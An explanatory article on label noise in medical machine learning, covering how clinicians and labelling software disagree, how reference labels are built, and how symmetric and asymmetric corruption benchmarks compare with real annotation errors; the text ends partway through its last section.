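# Synthetic and real annotation noise in medical machine learning: what controlled corruption benchmarks can show

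## What label noise is and why clinical data seldom have certain labels

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as retinal photographs with a disease grade or chest X-rays with a list of findings. Label noise is the disagreement between those labels and the true state of the patients. Medical datasets contain a lot of it. To find out how much harm it does and whether a training method can withstand it, researchers often take labels they believe to be right and deliberately change some of them. How well such a test predicts behaviour on real data depends on how closely the artificial errors resemble those that doctors and labelling software make.

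An example of real label noise comes from a Polish programme that photographed the eyes of people with diabetes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2022), three retina specialists graded the photographs. One patient's pictures showed many small haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), along with several image artefacts. The first specialist found no retinopathy in either eye, the second graded both eyes mild and the third graded both moderate. The three then discussed the case by teleconference and settled on mild. IDx-DR, screening software approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, put the same patient in its most severe category.

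If the programme had employed only the first specialist, its dataset would now record "no retinopathy" for this patient. The observed label is the one on record, right or wrong. The reference label is the one an experimenter treats as correct, which here could be "mild", the outcome of the teleconference. A reference label can come from a definitive test, an expert panel or a consensus, and some of these deserve much more trust than others. In this case, nobody examined the eyes by a better method, and the panel consisted of the same three people who had just disagreed. An annotator is any person or program, such as IDx-DR, that assigns a label.

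The noise rate is the share of observed labels that differ from the reference label. Grzybowski and colleagues used the majority grade as the reference when at least two of three specialists agreed, and held a discussion when all three differed. All three grades matched for 385 eyes, two matched for 256 and none matched for 28, which implies that about 16% of the individual grades differed from the reference. This understates the specialists' noise rate, because their own grades helped determine the reference.

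It also doesn't show where the errors fell. Of the 385 eyes on which everyone agreed, 361 were healthy, while only 2 of the 36 patients with a final grade worse than mild had received that grade from all three specialists. A transition matrix keeps this information in a table with one row for each true class and one column for each observed label. Each entry is the probability that a case of that class receives that label. If annotators recorded 30 of every 100 mildly diseased eyes as healthy, 60 as mild and 10 as moderate, the row for "mild" would be 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0. The same annotators can produce different noise rates in different clinics, because a clinic with more ill patients has more cases in the error-prone rows.

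### Why the true label is often missing

No further test can confirm a retinopathy grade, because the grade is itself a reading of the photograph. Skin cancer does have a further test. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* that examining tissue under a microscope remains the gold standard for diagnosing a skin lesion. But doctors take tissue from lesions that worry them. A mole that looks harmless is left in place, and its "benign" label rests on a quick look or on the patient not returning with a problem.

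Hospital records have the same gap. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory results and count patients without a result as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains that researchers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction whom doctors test. If the tests are accurate, as Chang and colleagues assume for simplicity, the only label errors are ill patients who were not tested and are recorded as healthy. How often this happens depends on whom doctors test, and Chang and colleagues cite lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biases in the cardiac evaluation of women. Reviewing the full charts could recover some of the missed cases, but this can be prohibitively expensive for a large database.

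Many diagnoses also impose categories on a continuous range. Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, and the World Health Organization's criteria require that abnormal plasma cells of a single lineage make up at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that these cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, so deciding what counts as a plasma cell in a borderline case takes judgement. A few such decisions can move a patient over the 10% threshold. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, doctors who once treated sepsis as a yes-or-no diagnosis now think of it as a spectrum too.

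Expert labels are expensive, even where a careful expert could give a good answer. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 papers and found researchers turning to crowd workers, text-processing software and the predictions of other models. In one prominent case, software extracted the training labels for CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, from the radiologists' reports (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*).

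A radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's clinical question, not to list everything visible in the image, and may leave out a finding that everyone on the ward already knows about. Better extraction software cannot recover what the report omits. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found that labels from chest X-ray reports were inadequate even when radiologists extracted them. Billing codes, another common source of labels, have a similar problem because hospitals choose them with payment in mind, and two patients with the same disease can receive different codes.

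### Slips, biases and cases the evidence does not settle

Researchers use the word "noise" for at least three different things, and an experimenter simulating noise has to know which one they mean to simulate.

A slip is an error that the annotator would probably not repeat. The grade given to the patient with the haemorrhages is a likely example. Grzybowski and colleagues could find no good reason for a grade of "no retinopathy" despite so many lesions, and attributed it to ordinary human fallibility. Tiredness, distraction and typing errors all produce slips. A second reading catches many of them.

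A second reading does not remove a systematic bias. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked eight experts to classify retinal images of premature infants for plus disease, an abnormal widening and twisting of the vessels that affects the decision to treat. The experts agreed poorly, but when the researchers arranged the images by severity, they found that each expert consistently applied a personal cut point, so one would diagnose plus disease at a degree of abnormality that another regularly let pass. Scattered errors tend to cancel out over many examples in training, but a model trained on one expert's labels can learn that expert's cut point as though it were part of the disease.

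Some cases cannot be settled from the available evidence, however careful and well calibrated the annotator is. Cino and colleagues looked for such cases in dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained 25 neural networks on a public collection and selected 190 images that the networks consistently misclassified. They then showed these, mixed with 80 easy images, to six dermatologists who each had more than 20 years' experience. Agreement between the dermatologists' diagnoses and the dataset's labels, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones.

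Wrong labels or unclear images could explain that collapse. Every network and every dermatologist would disagree with a plainly wrong label, so the selection must have included some mislabeled images along with the unclear ones. The dermatologists' agreement with one another is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the dataset's labels, and it also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275. If wrong labels were the only cause, the dermatologists should have agreed with one another about as well as before. Some of the images therefore seem to contain too little information. Poor image quality explains part of this, since the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or similar defects.

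Annotators can also disagree because their instructions don't cover a case. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes this problem, which calls for clearer instructions, from cases where the data contain too little information and need to be improved or left out. Two of the Polish patients exposed a gap in the instructions. Their retinas had scars from earlier laser treatment, and the specialists were unsure how to grade a treated eye. Their consensus grade was moderate for one patient and mild for the other. Yet ophthalmologists generally regard such patients as having the most advanced form of the disease, whether or not it is currently active, and Grzybowski and colleagues concede that this lends support to the software's grade of "severe". An experimenter who used the consensus as the reference label would have counted the software's better answer as an error.

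Unsettled cases fit badly with the idea of one true label, partly because a true label can exist without being evident from the available information. A skin lesion is either malignant or not, but a photograph may not show which, so even a careful annotator can label it wrongly. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) divides the uncertainty in medical labels into a part that comes from unreliable annotation and a part inherent in the limited information. Better annotators would reduce only the first part.

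It is doubtful that a borderline plasma cell has a true label. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about such a cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. The argument is much weaker for conditions that later become clear, as a melanoma does when it spreads. Where the argument holds, the concept of label noise fits poorly. Each row of a transition matrix represents a true class, so a cell without one belongs to no row. The noise rate counts whichever label the panel rejects as an error, although a different panel could choose that label.

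Most work on label noise assumes that each case has a single definite label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), which proposes a way to find wrong labels, states this assumption openly and treats uncertain labels as a separate problem. The assumption also affects scoring. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), forcing every case into one class favours models that match the forced label over models that report a realistic degree of doubt. One alternative is to record a probability for each class, so that a cell on which experts split evenly is recorded as an even split.

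### How to test robustness when the truth is uncertain

Measuring a model's robustness to wrong labels requires correct labels, at least for the cases used to score it. But wrong labels are a problem in medicine largely because correct ones are so hard to get. Wei and colleagues say the need for a clean dataset is the main obstacle to evaluating noisy-label methods, which are training methods designed to reduce the harm from wrong labels.

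They found two common ways round it. One is to train on labels with real annotation noise, the errors that arose when people or software labelled the data, and to obtain better labels for the test cases. DRTiD, a set of 3,100 retinal photographs, allows this because it holds both the grades of community health workers and those of an expert consensus. Wei and colleagues recommend this route wherever such labels exist. The other is the controlled corruption benchmark, in which the experimenter supplies the errors. Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, ran a simple one on pulse recordings from intensive care, where the task was to tell good recordings from bad. It had four steps:

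1. Take labels assumed to be clean. Five annotators had sorted 78,278 half-minute recordings into good and bad.
2. Corrupt the training labels. Ding and colleagues flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them at random, to imitate fatigue. In separate runs they flipped the same percentages within one class only, to imitate an annotator with a bias.
3. Train the models on the corrupted labels. They compared two neural networks with two older kinds of classifier.
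4. Score the models on uncorrupted test labels. These came from 13 other patients.

As the noise grew from 10% to 50%, one of the older classifiers, a support vector machine, lost up to 30% in accuracy, while the neural networks lost less. Adding noise this way takes little work and gives the experimenter exact control over the kind and amount of error.

The weak point is the first step's assumption that the original labels are correct. The five annotators all labelled the same 100 recordings as a trial, with high agreement (kappa 0.87), and then divided up the rest, so nearly every training label comes from one person's reading. Any errors they made stay in the data alongside the artificial ones. If 5% of the labels in a two-class task are already wrong and the experimenter flips 20% at random, about 23% end up wrong, because some of the flips correct wrong labels. The annotators could also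 answer "not sure", and Ding and colleagues discarded those recordings. That is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removes the unsettled cases before the experiment, so the results describe a model's tolerance of slips and biases only on the cases that remain.

The second step has the most influence on what a benchmark imitates, and designers choose among three main kinds of simulated noise. Symmetric noise flips a label to any other class with equal probability, as in the random flips that stood for fatigue. In asymmetric noise, the probabilities depend on the true class but not on the individual case. For example, an annotator might often record mild disease as healthy but seldom the reverse. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on both the case and its class, so a blurred photograph or a borderline cell is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

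## How clinical annotators err and how reference labels are made

Choosing among symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise requires some knowledge of how annotators err. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which several people label the same cases. These studies measure disagreement, which differs from error because two annotators can agree on the same mistake. Counting errors requires a reference label, and how researchers produce that label determines which errors they can detect.

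### Neighbouring grades and hard cases

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied disagreement and error in grading diabetic retinopathy. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 retinal photographs, then discussed each one they had graded differently until they agreed. Three other ophthalmologists independently graded the same photographs. The table below uses the specialists' agreed grade as the reference label. Each row shows, for one reference label, the share of photographs that received each majority grade from the ophthalmologists, so the table is a transition matrix for real annotators.

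| Reference grade | Photographs | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,475 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% | <1% |
| Mild | 125 | 54% | 30% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Moderate | 144 | 14% | 10% | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| Severe | 50 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Proliferative | 16 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

The overall noise rate is about 11%, but it ranges from 3% for healthy eyes to 70% for mild disease. The ophthalmologists called more of the mild cases healthy than mild. In 157 of their 193 disagreements with the specialists, they were off by one step on the scale.

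A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each disagreement. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, which explained 69 cases and nearly always lowered the grade by one step. Image artefacts explained another 39. In 33 of those, the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade, presumably because they mistook a blemish for a lesion. Both the chance of an error and its direction therefore depended on what was in the photograph as well as on its grade. An eye with one faint microaneurysm is much easier to mislabel than an eye with ten clear ones, even if the correct grade for both is "mild".

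Prostate cancer grading is similar. Pathologists use the Gleason system. They judge how far the glands in a tissue sample have lost their normal structure, assign patterns from 3 to 5, and combine the patterns into a grade from 1 to 5. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025), Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues recruited 54 pathologists to annotate 1,015 tissue images that already had a Gleason score. Most of the pathologists' disagreements with the existing scores were at the border between patterns 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the kappa between pathologists is 0.43 to 0.67, and the border between 3 and 4 directly affects whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

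Annotators also disagree more on some samples than on others. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three pathologists on each of two sets of Swedish biopsy samples. They used a version of kappa that weights a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. On 347 randomly chosen samples, each pathologist's average agreement with the other two was between 0.90 and 0.94. On 548 cancerous samples whose score two pathologists had already disputed, it was between 0.57 and 0.67. The comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because selecting disputed samples guarantees some disagreement and the disputed set contained no benign tissue, which is the easiest to agree on.

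Arrivat, Peyret and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the disagreement reflects something in the tissue, in *Leveraging whole slide difficulty in Multiple Instance Learning*. They measured the difficulty of each slide by the disagreement between an expert and a non-expert pathologist. Models that used this measure during training graded prostate cancer better than models that did not. If the disagreements had fallen on slides at random, they probably would not have helped.

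Annotators disagree much less on some tasks. The five annotators of Ding and colleagues, who reached a kappa of 0.87, had to decide only whether a pulse recording was good or bad. They could compare it with the patient's electrocardiogram, and a recording was bad if it failed any of three written conditions. If 30% of the trial recordings were bad, as in the full training set, that kappa means two annotators disagreed on only 5% or 6% of them. Pathologists can also agree this well when the choice is narrow. In *Association Between Biopsy PD-L1 Combined Positive Score and Pathological Upgrading*, two specialists in urological pathology had a kappa of 0.92 when deciding whether surgically removed prostates had grade 1 or grade 2 cancer.

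### Personal habits, instructions and shared mistakes

Two competent annotators can have very different transition matrices. *The PAR dataset* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) contains 339 slides of prostate biopsies from Erbil, Iraq, graded independently by pathologists. The first pathologist called 164 slides benign, gave 97 a grade of 2 or 3, and gave 41 the highest grade, 5. The second graded all but a few of the same slides and called 208 benign, gave only 15 a grade of 2 or 3, and gave 86 a grade of 5. The second pathologist used both ends of the scale more, and was neither stricter nor more lenient overall. Simulating personal bias by moving all of an annotator's grades up or down would not reproduce this pattern.

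Laboratories also differ. Flach, Willemse and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, analysed the biopsy reports of 35,258 Dutch patients from 40 laboratories. The share of cancers with grade 1, for which doctors consider monitoring instead of treatment, ranged from 19.7% to 44.3% across laboratories. Differences between their patients don't seem to be the main reason, since adjusting for age, the number of samples and PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) slightly widened the range in the 10,294 reports with enough information. Between pathologists in one laboratory, the share ranged from 21.6% to 67.5%. Chance may explain some of that gap, because the study included anyone who had graded at least 20 cancers. Still, a dataset pooled from many laboratories is unlikely to have a single transition matrix, and a model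 trained on one laboratory's labels may face different errors in another's.

Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. In the P-SMART study, published as *Prostate*, 43 readers from 16 countries assigned 156 marked regions on MRI scans to the top, middle or bottom of the prostate. Their kappa was 0.399 with the standard definitions and 0.571 with a new, simpler set. The retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues had a similar problem with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some of them referred any patient with fatty deposits within two optic-disc widths of the centre, while the protocol's limit was one. Krause and colleagues left these independent grades out of their later analyses, where the difference in rules would have looked like annotator error.

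Annotators can also make the same mistake, and comparing their labels won't reveal it. A speck of dust on a camera lens puts the same false lesion on many photographs, and Krause and colleagues found that such artefacts caused disagreements across many images. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ran three AI models on the Iraqi slides and compared the results with both pathologists' grades. On nine slides, at least two of the models made a serious error when judged against either pathologist's grades, such as calling a cancer of grade 2 or above benign. A third pathologist read these nine slides without seeing any earlier result. With his reading as the reference label, 18 of the models' 21 serious errors on these slides no longer counted as serious. The first two pathologists may have made the same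 mistakes, but the third said he would have needed an extra staining test to confirm the diagnosis on every one of the nine slides, so the images alone may not be enough to settle the diagnoses.

The labelling procedure can lead annotators to make the same mistakes. Mittmann and colleagues showed their annotators each image's existing Gleason score as guidance and encouraged them to depart from it if they disagreed. Annotators who start from the same score may repeat its errors, and their agreement then makes the label look more certain than it is.

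### Missed findings and labels taken from reports

An annotator grading a photograph has to enter some grade, but one marking findings on a chest X-ray can overlook a finding and leave no mark. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, propose a measure of agreement for such tasks and apply it to several collections, including VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays marked by multiple annotators. They separate disagreements about where a finding is, what it is, and whether it exists. A missing mark counts as a decision that the finding is absent only if the annotator was supposed to look for it. Otherwise, a finding that the annotator ruled out would look the same in the dataset as one that nobody asked about. Simulated noise that only swaps one disease name for another does not reproduce overlooked findings.

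Software that extracts labels from written reports can misread them, which adds to any errors already in the reports. Extraction is easy when the report states the label in a fixed form. Flach and colleagues used simple text-matching rules to extract Gleason grades, which pathologists write in forms such as "3 + 4", from free-text reports. On 931 randomly chosen reports, the rules agreed with manual extraction 99.4% of the time. That figure measures only how accurately the rules copied what the reports said. The same rules copied grades from laboratories that differed by a factor of two in how often they gave grade 1.

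When a report contained several grades, Flach and colleagues' rules kept the highest. That is reasonable for predicting a patient's prognosis, but it would be the wrong label for most of the individual tissue samples. Flach and colleagues gave up on extracting the number of samples and other patient details because too many of the 931 free-text reports lacked them.

Chest X-ray findings are harder to extract from reports than a Gleason grade. A report may say that there is no sign of pneumonia, that pneumonia cannot be excluded, or that the appearance is unchanged since last week. A rule that misreads one of these phrases will misread it every time, so its errors will be concentrated among patients whose radiologists favour that phrase. A language model can handle more varied wording, but if the dataset allows only "yes" or "no", it still has to choose one for "cannot be excluded". If it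 always chooses "yes", it systematically overcalls the finding. These errors vary from case to case with the wording of the report rather than the difficulty of the image, so even a clear X-ray can get a wrong label if its report is hedged.

### Majority votes

The simplest way to make a reference label from several annotators is to take the label that most of them chose. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of cases in a two-class task, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, or if all three are wrong, which happens in 0.1³ = 0.1%. The reference label is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the three annotators instead err on the same cases, the reference label is still wrong in 10% of cases.

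Voting also helps less where individual error rates are high, even if the errors are independent. Each of the three ophthalmologists in the retinopathy study missed about a quarter of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. If their misses were independent, a majority vote would miss about 15% of these eyes, and the actual majority vote missed 16%. The retina specialists did somewhat better, but their majority vote still missed 12%.

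The closeness of 15% and 16% suggests that the ophthalmologists missed the same diseased eyes about as often as they would by chance if their errors were independent. However, the comparison leaves out lesions that all three specialists missed, because they discussed only the photographs on which they had differed. The reference label for such an eye is wrong, and an ophthalmologist who also missed the lesion is counted as correct.

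A vote can also fail to produce an answer when there are more than two classes, because three annotators can each choose a different label.

### Statistical fusion

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Statistical fusion estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly, without needing a reference label. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, does this for class labels. STAPLE, which appeared in 2004 and became the standard method for combining outlines, applies the same idea to every pixel. Both start from a guess at each annotator's transition matrix and then alternate between two steps:

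1. Estimate the truth. For each case, the probability of a true class is proportional to the share of that class in the data, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if that class were the true one.
2. Estimate the annotators. Treat those probabilities as the truth and recalculate each annotator's transition matrix from them.

The process stops when the estimates settle. To illustrate the weighting, suppose two classes are equally common, one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. If the first annotator says "disease" and the other two say "healthy", the first vote favours disease by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The other two votes each favour healthy by 7 to 3, or about 5.4 to 1 combined. The weighted result is therefore "disease", whereas a majority vote would have given "healthy".

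Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true class. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (Renjie He, 2026) sets out this condition and three others: there must be at least three annotators, no class may be very rare, and for every true class each annotator must give the right label more often than any wrong one. Medical data can easily break these conditions. Annotators who trained at the same hospital may share habits, which makes the method overconfident in the labels they agree on. In the retinopathy table, the ophthalmologists' majority grade fails the last condition because mild disease was graded "none" more often than "mild". A fusion method with no other information could not identify the less common label as the correct one.

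Renjie He compared STAPLE with majority voting on artificial images of an ellipse, using simulated annotators and a known correct outline. The comparison used Dice scores, which measure the overlap between two outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). When the ellipse filled 29% of the image, the two methods did about equally well, with STAPLE scoring 0.91 and voting 0.93. At 9%, STAPLE scored 0.43 and voting 0.89. At 0.5%, which is closer to the size of a small tumour on a scan, STAPLE scored 0.05 and voting 0.56.

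One problem is that STAPLE often behaved like a vote with a low threshold. With three annotators, its outline was identical to the area that at least one had marked, and with ten or more it was almost identical to the area that about a third had marked. Van Leemput and Sabuncu had derived this behaviour mathematically in 2014. Most pixels in a medical image are background that all annotators agree on, which makes the annotators look about equally reliable. STAPLE then gives them nearly equal weights, so its result differs little from that of a simple vote.

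The starting guess mattered too. The best and worst of 20 starting guesses differed by 0.54 in Dice score with five annotators, but by only 0.03 with ten.

Renjie He instead attributes the collapse on small structures to a shortage of structure pixels, which drives the estimate towards an empty outline. The scores seem to fit the low-bar explanation better, because an empty outline scores 0, whereas a score of 0.05 is about what an outline would get if it contained the tiny ellipse and a fifth of the whole image. The simulated annotators mislabelled background pixels at random, and a low bar lets many of these stray pixels in. Human annotators rarely scatter marks across empty background, so STAPLE may do better on real outlines than in this test. Renjie He recommends majority voting as the default for up to ten annotators, particularly for small structures. The advice is sensible because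 voting is simple, but it rests on artificial ellipses and still needs a trial on clinical scans.

### Discussion, arbiters and tissue

Discussion lets a lone annotator point out a finding that a majority vote would discard. When the retina specialists discussed their disagreements, the agreed grade differed from their earlier majority grade for 113 photographs and was higher for 97 of them. Most of the change came from 80 eyes with mild or moderate disease that the majority had called healthy.

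The agreed grade is still the product of one group. Krause and colleagues report that the written definitions left grey areas, such as whether to grade an eye with numerous haemorrhages as moderate or severe, and that the specialists resolved many disagreements by settling on more precise definitions. Another group might have settled on different ones. The specialists also said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in everyday practice, so some apparent errors in ordinary clinical labels may be correct by the looser standard that clinics use. Discussion is also slow, and Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 photographs, which they kept for adjusting the model, separate from the more than 1.6 million used for training.

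In a less labor-intensive arrangement, two annotators label every case and a third, usually more senior, decides where they differ. If each of the first two errs independently 10% of the time in a two-class task, they agree on a wrong label in 1% of cases and differ in 18%. An arbiter who is also wrong 10% of the time adds 1.8%, for a total error of 2.8%, the same as in a majority vote of three. A perfect arbiter would remove the 1.8% but not the 1%, because the arbiter reviews only disagreements. If the first two annotators tend to make the same mistakes, more wrong labels go unreviewed.

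Some projects divide annotation by level of expertise instead. For *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, trained undergraduates marked the glands on 546 prostate slides under the supervision of senior reviewers, and a pathologist with over 30 years' experience verified the result. An expert still checks every slide, at a fraction of the cost of having experts do all the annotation, but a reviewer who starts from finished annotations may accept a label for a borderline gland that they would not have chosen themselves.

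Researchers who work with scans often use tissue samples as a more objective reference, but grading tissue is also a human judgement. In *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1*, which tested a scoring system for prostate MRI, the reference label came from biopsy. A trainee pathologist drafted each biopsy report and a senior one issued it. When the study's own pathologist disagreed with the report, an independent pathologist settled the case. This label is subject to the same disagreements over Gleason grading described above.

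A needle biopsy samples only a small part of the organ. *Updates and controversies in contemporary grading of clear cell renal cell carcinoma* cites a meta-analysis of kidney cancer in which the biopsy grade matched the grade from the surgically removed kidney in 62.5% of cases. The surgical specimen gives a better reference label, but it is available only for patients who have surgery.

A patient's later outcome does not depend on anyone's reading of an image. Muhammad Ali and colleagues argue that grading models must ultimately be tested against outcomes, because agreement with pathologists cannot show that a model is better than they are. Ji and colleagues tried this in an exploratory study of 965 prostate cancer patients. Patients to whom the AI model assigned grade 3 were about twice as likely to die of the disease as those to whom it assigned grade 1. The model found no cancer in the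 samples of 58 patients, 18 of whom later died of prostate cancer. All the patients had a confirmed diagnosis, so the model probably missed cancer in some of the 58.

Researchers can use survival to test whether a set of grades is informative on average, but it is a poor reference label for a single sample. A patient with an aggressive tumour may survive because treatment worked, or may die of something else first, and in prostate cancer the outcome may not be known for more than a decade.

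### Errors in the test labels

Some errors will remain in the reference labels whichever method researchers use to make them. If these errors are independent of the models' errors, they lower every model's score and narrow the gaps between models, but on average they don't change the ranking. Suppose 10% of the reference labels in a two-class task are wrong. A classifier that is truly 95% accurate matches the reference when both are right (0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%), so it scores 86%. A classifier that is truly 90% accurate scores 81% + 1% = 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and could easily go undetected in a small test set.

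Correlated errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose the weaker classifier gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong, and the reference label is also wrong in 5 of those 10. The classifier matches the reference on those 5. It disagrees with the reference on the 5 cases where only the classifier is wrong and the 5 where only the reference is wrong, so it scores 90%, above the better classifier's 86%. It scores higher than the better classifier whenever it shares more than 3 of its 10 errors with the reference. This could well happen if the same annotators or software labelled both the training and test data, since a model can learn the errors they tend to make.

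The retinopathy study contains a real case of test labels hiding an improvement. Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images and measured how well it detected mild or worse disease, using the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when the reference label was the agreed grade, but changed little when it was the specialists' majority vote. This is probably because the sharper images made microaneurysms visible to the model. Many of these were missed in the majority vote, so the model's new detections would have counted as false alarms under that reference.

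Annotator disagreement may already limit what benchmarks can measure on tasks that involve finding objects in images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treat agreement between annotators as a practical upper limit on a model's score, and report that current models have reached it. Above that limit, a higher score may mean that a model finds more objects, or only that it copies the annotators' habits more closely.

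Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* that wrong test labels can hide the effect of wrong training labels. The task was to find calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays. One dentist drew a tight box around each deposit, and a second checked the boxes. The researchers then enlarged or shrank all the boxes by a fixed factor, trained a detection model on each version, and tested each model both against the accurate boxes and against boxes with the same distortion as its training data. They scored the models by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detection counted as correct if the predicted box and the test box overlapped by more than half of their combined area.

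The model trained on accurate boxes scored 0.77. A model trained on boxes of twice the correct area scored 0.24 against accurate boxes, but showed no significant loss against boxes that were also too large. Tests against oversized boxes still showed no significant loss at up to 60 times the correct area, and at six times the area the score was significantly higher than 0.77. A researcher who took the training and test images from the same badly labelled collection would not have noticed the problem.

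However, the fall to 0.24 makes the damage look worse than it was. A box with twice the correct area and the same centre overlaps the correct box by exactly half, which is the limit for a correct detection. A model that found every deposit and reproduced the oversized boxes would therefore fail about as often as it passed. In an example Büttner and colleagues checked, the calculus itself was still the part of the image that influenced the model most, even after training on boxes 100 times too large. The model had learned where the deposits were, but it had also learned the annotators' habit of drawing boxes too large. Boxes that were too small did more fundamental harm and lowered the score on both tests.

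In a second experiment, Büttner and colleagues imitated three annotators with different habits by leaving a third of the boxes accurate, enlarging a third and shrinking a third. Here the distorted test labels made the model look worse than it was. With test boxes distorted in the same way, the score fell significantly once the box areas deviated by 20%, but with accurate test boxes it did so only at 30%. The model could average out the inconsistent sizes in training, but it could not predict the size of each distorted test box.

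## Flipping labels by class: symmetric and asymmetric noise

Simulating errors by class takes only a transition matrix and a random number generator. For each training case, the experimenter draws an observed label using the probabilities in the matrix row for its reference label. The amount of noise in a small class can vary considerably between runs, which is one reason to repeat the procedure several times. In a class of 16 cases, each with a 20% chance of error, about three labels will be wrong on average, but there is a 3% chance that none will be.

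### Four matrices for five retinopathy grades

Each matrix below gives a noise rate of 20% on a dataset with equal numbers of the five grades. Symmetric noise divides the errors equally among the wrong grades:

| Reference grade | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mild | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 5% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
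| Severe | 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Proliferative | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

Symmetric noise relabels a healthy eye as "proliferative" as often as "mild". Among the 1,475 healthy eyes in the study by Krause and colleagues, the ophthalmologists' majority grade was "mild" 32 times and "proliferative" once. Symmetric noise at 20% would produce about 74 of each.

Next-class noise is a form of asymmetric noise that moves every error one step along the list:

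| Reference grade | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Severe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Proliferative | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Most of these errors assign a neighbouring grade, as real ones do. The exception is the last row, because the simplest rule relabels the last class as the first. This is harmless for a list of organs, but here it records one in five of the worst-affected eyes as healthy. All the other errors raise the grade, whereas about six in ten of the ophthalmologists' errors lowered it.

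Paired-class noise swaps classes that resemble each other. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, defines asymmetric noise as pairwise flipping of this kind. With five grades, one has no partner:

| Reference grade | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
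| Severe | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Proliferative | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paired grades need a 25% error rate to bring the whole dataset to 20%. The pairing also rules out confusion between mild and moderate disease, even though that confusion is common in practice. Designers usually choose the pairs from medical knowledge. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) relabelled melanomas as ordinary moles and swapped the labels of two kinds of white blood cell, lymphocytes and monocytes. These mistakes are plausible, but the designer still invents the error rates.

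An experimenter with two sets of labels for the same cases can measure the matrix instead, by counting how often each reference label received each observed label and dividing by the row total. The matrix from Krause and colleagues, with its 11% noise rate on mostly healthy eyes, would give 29% on equal numbers of each grade. Multiplying all its error probabilities by 0.69 brings that down to 20% (some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding):

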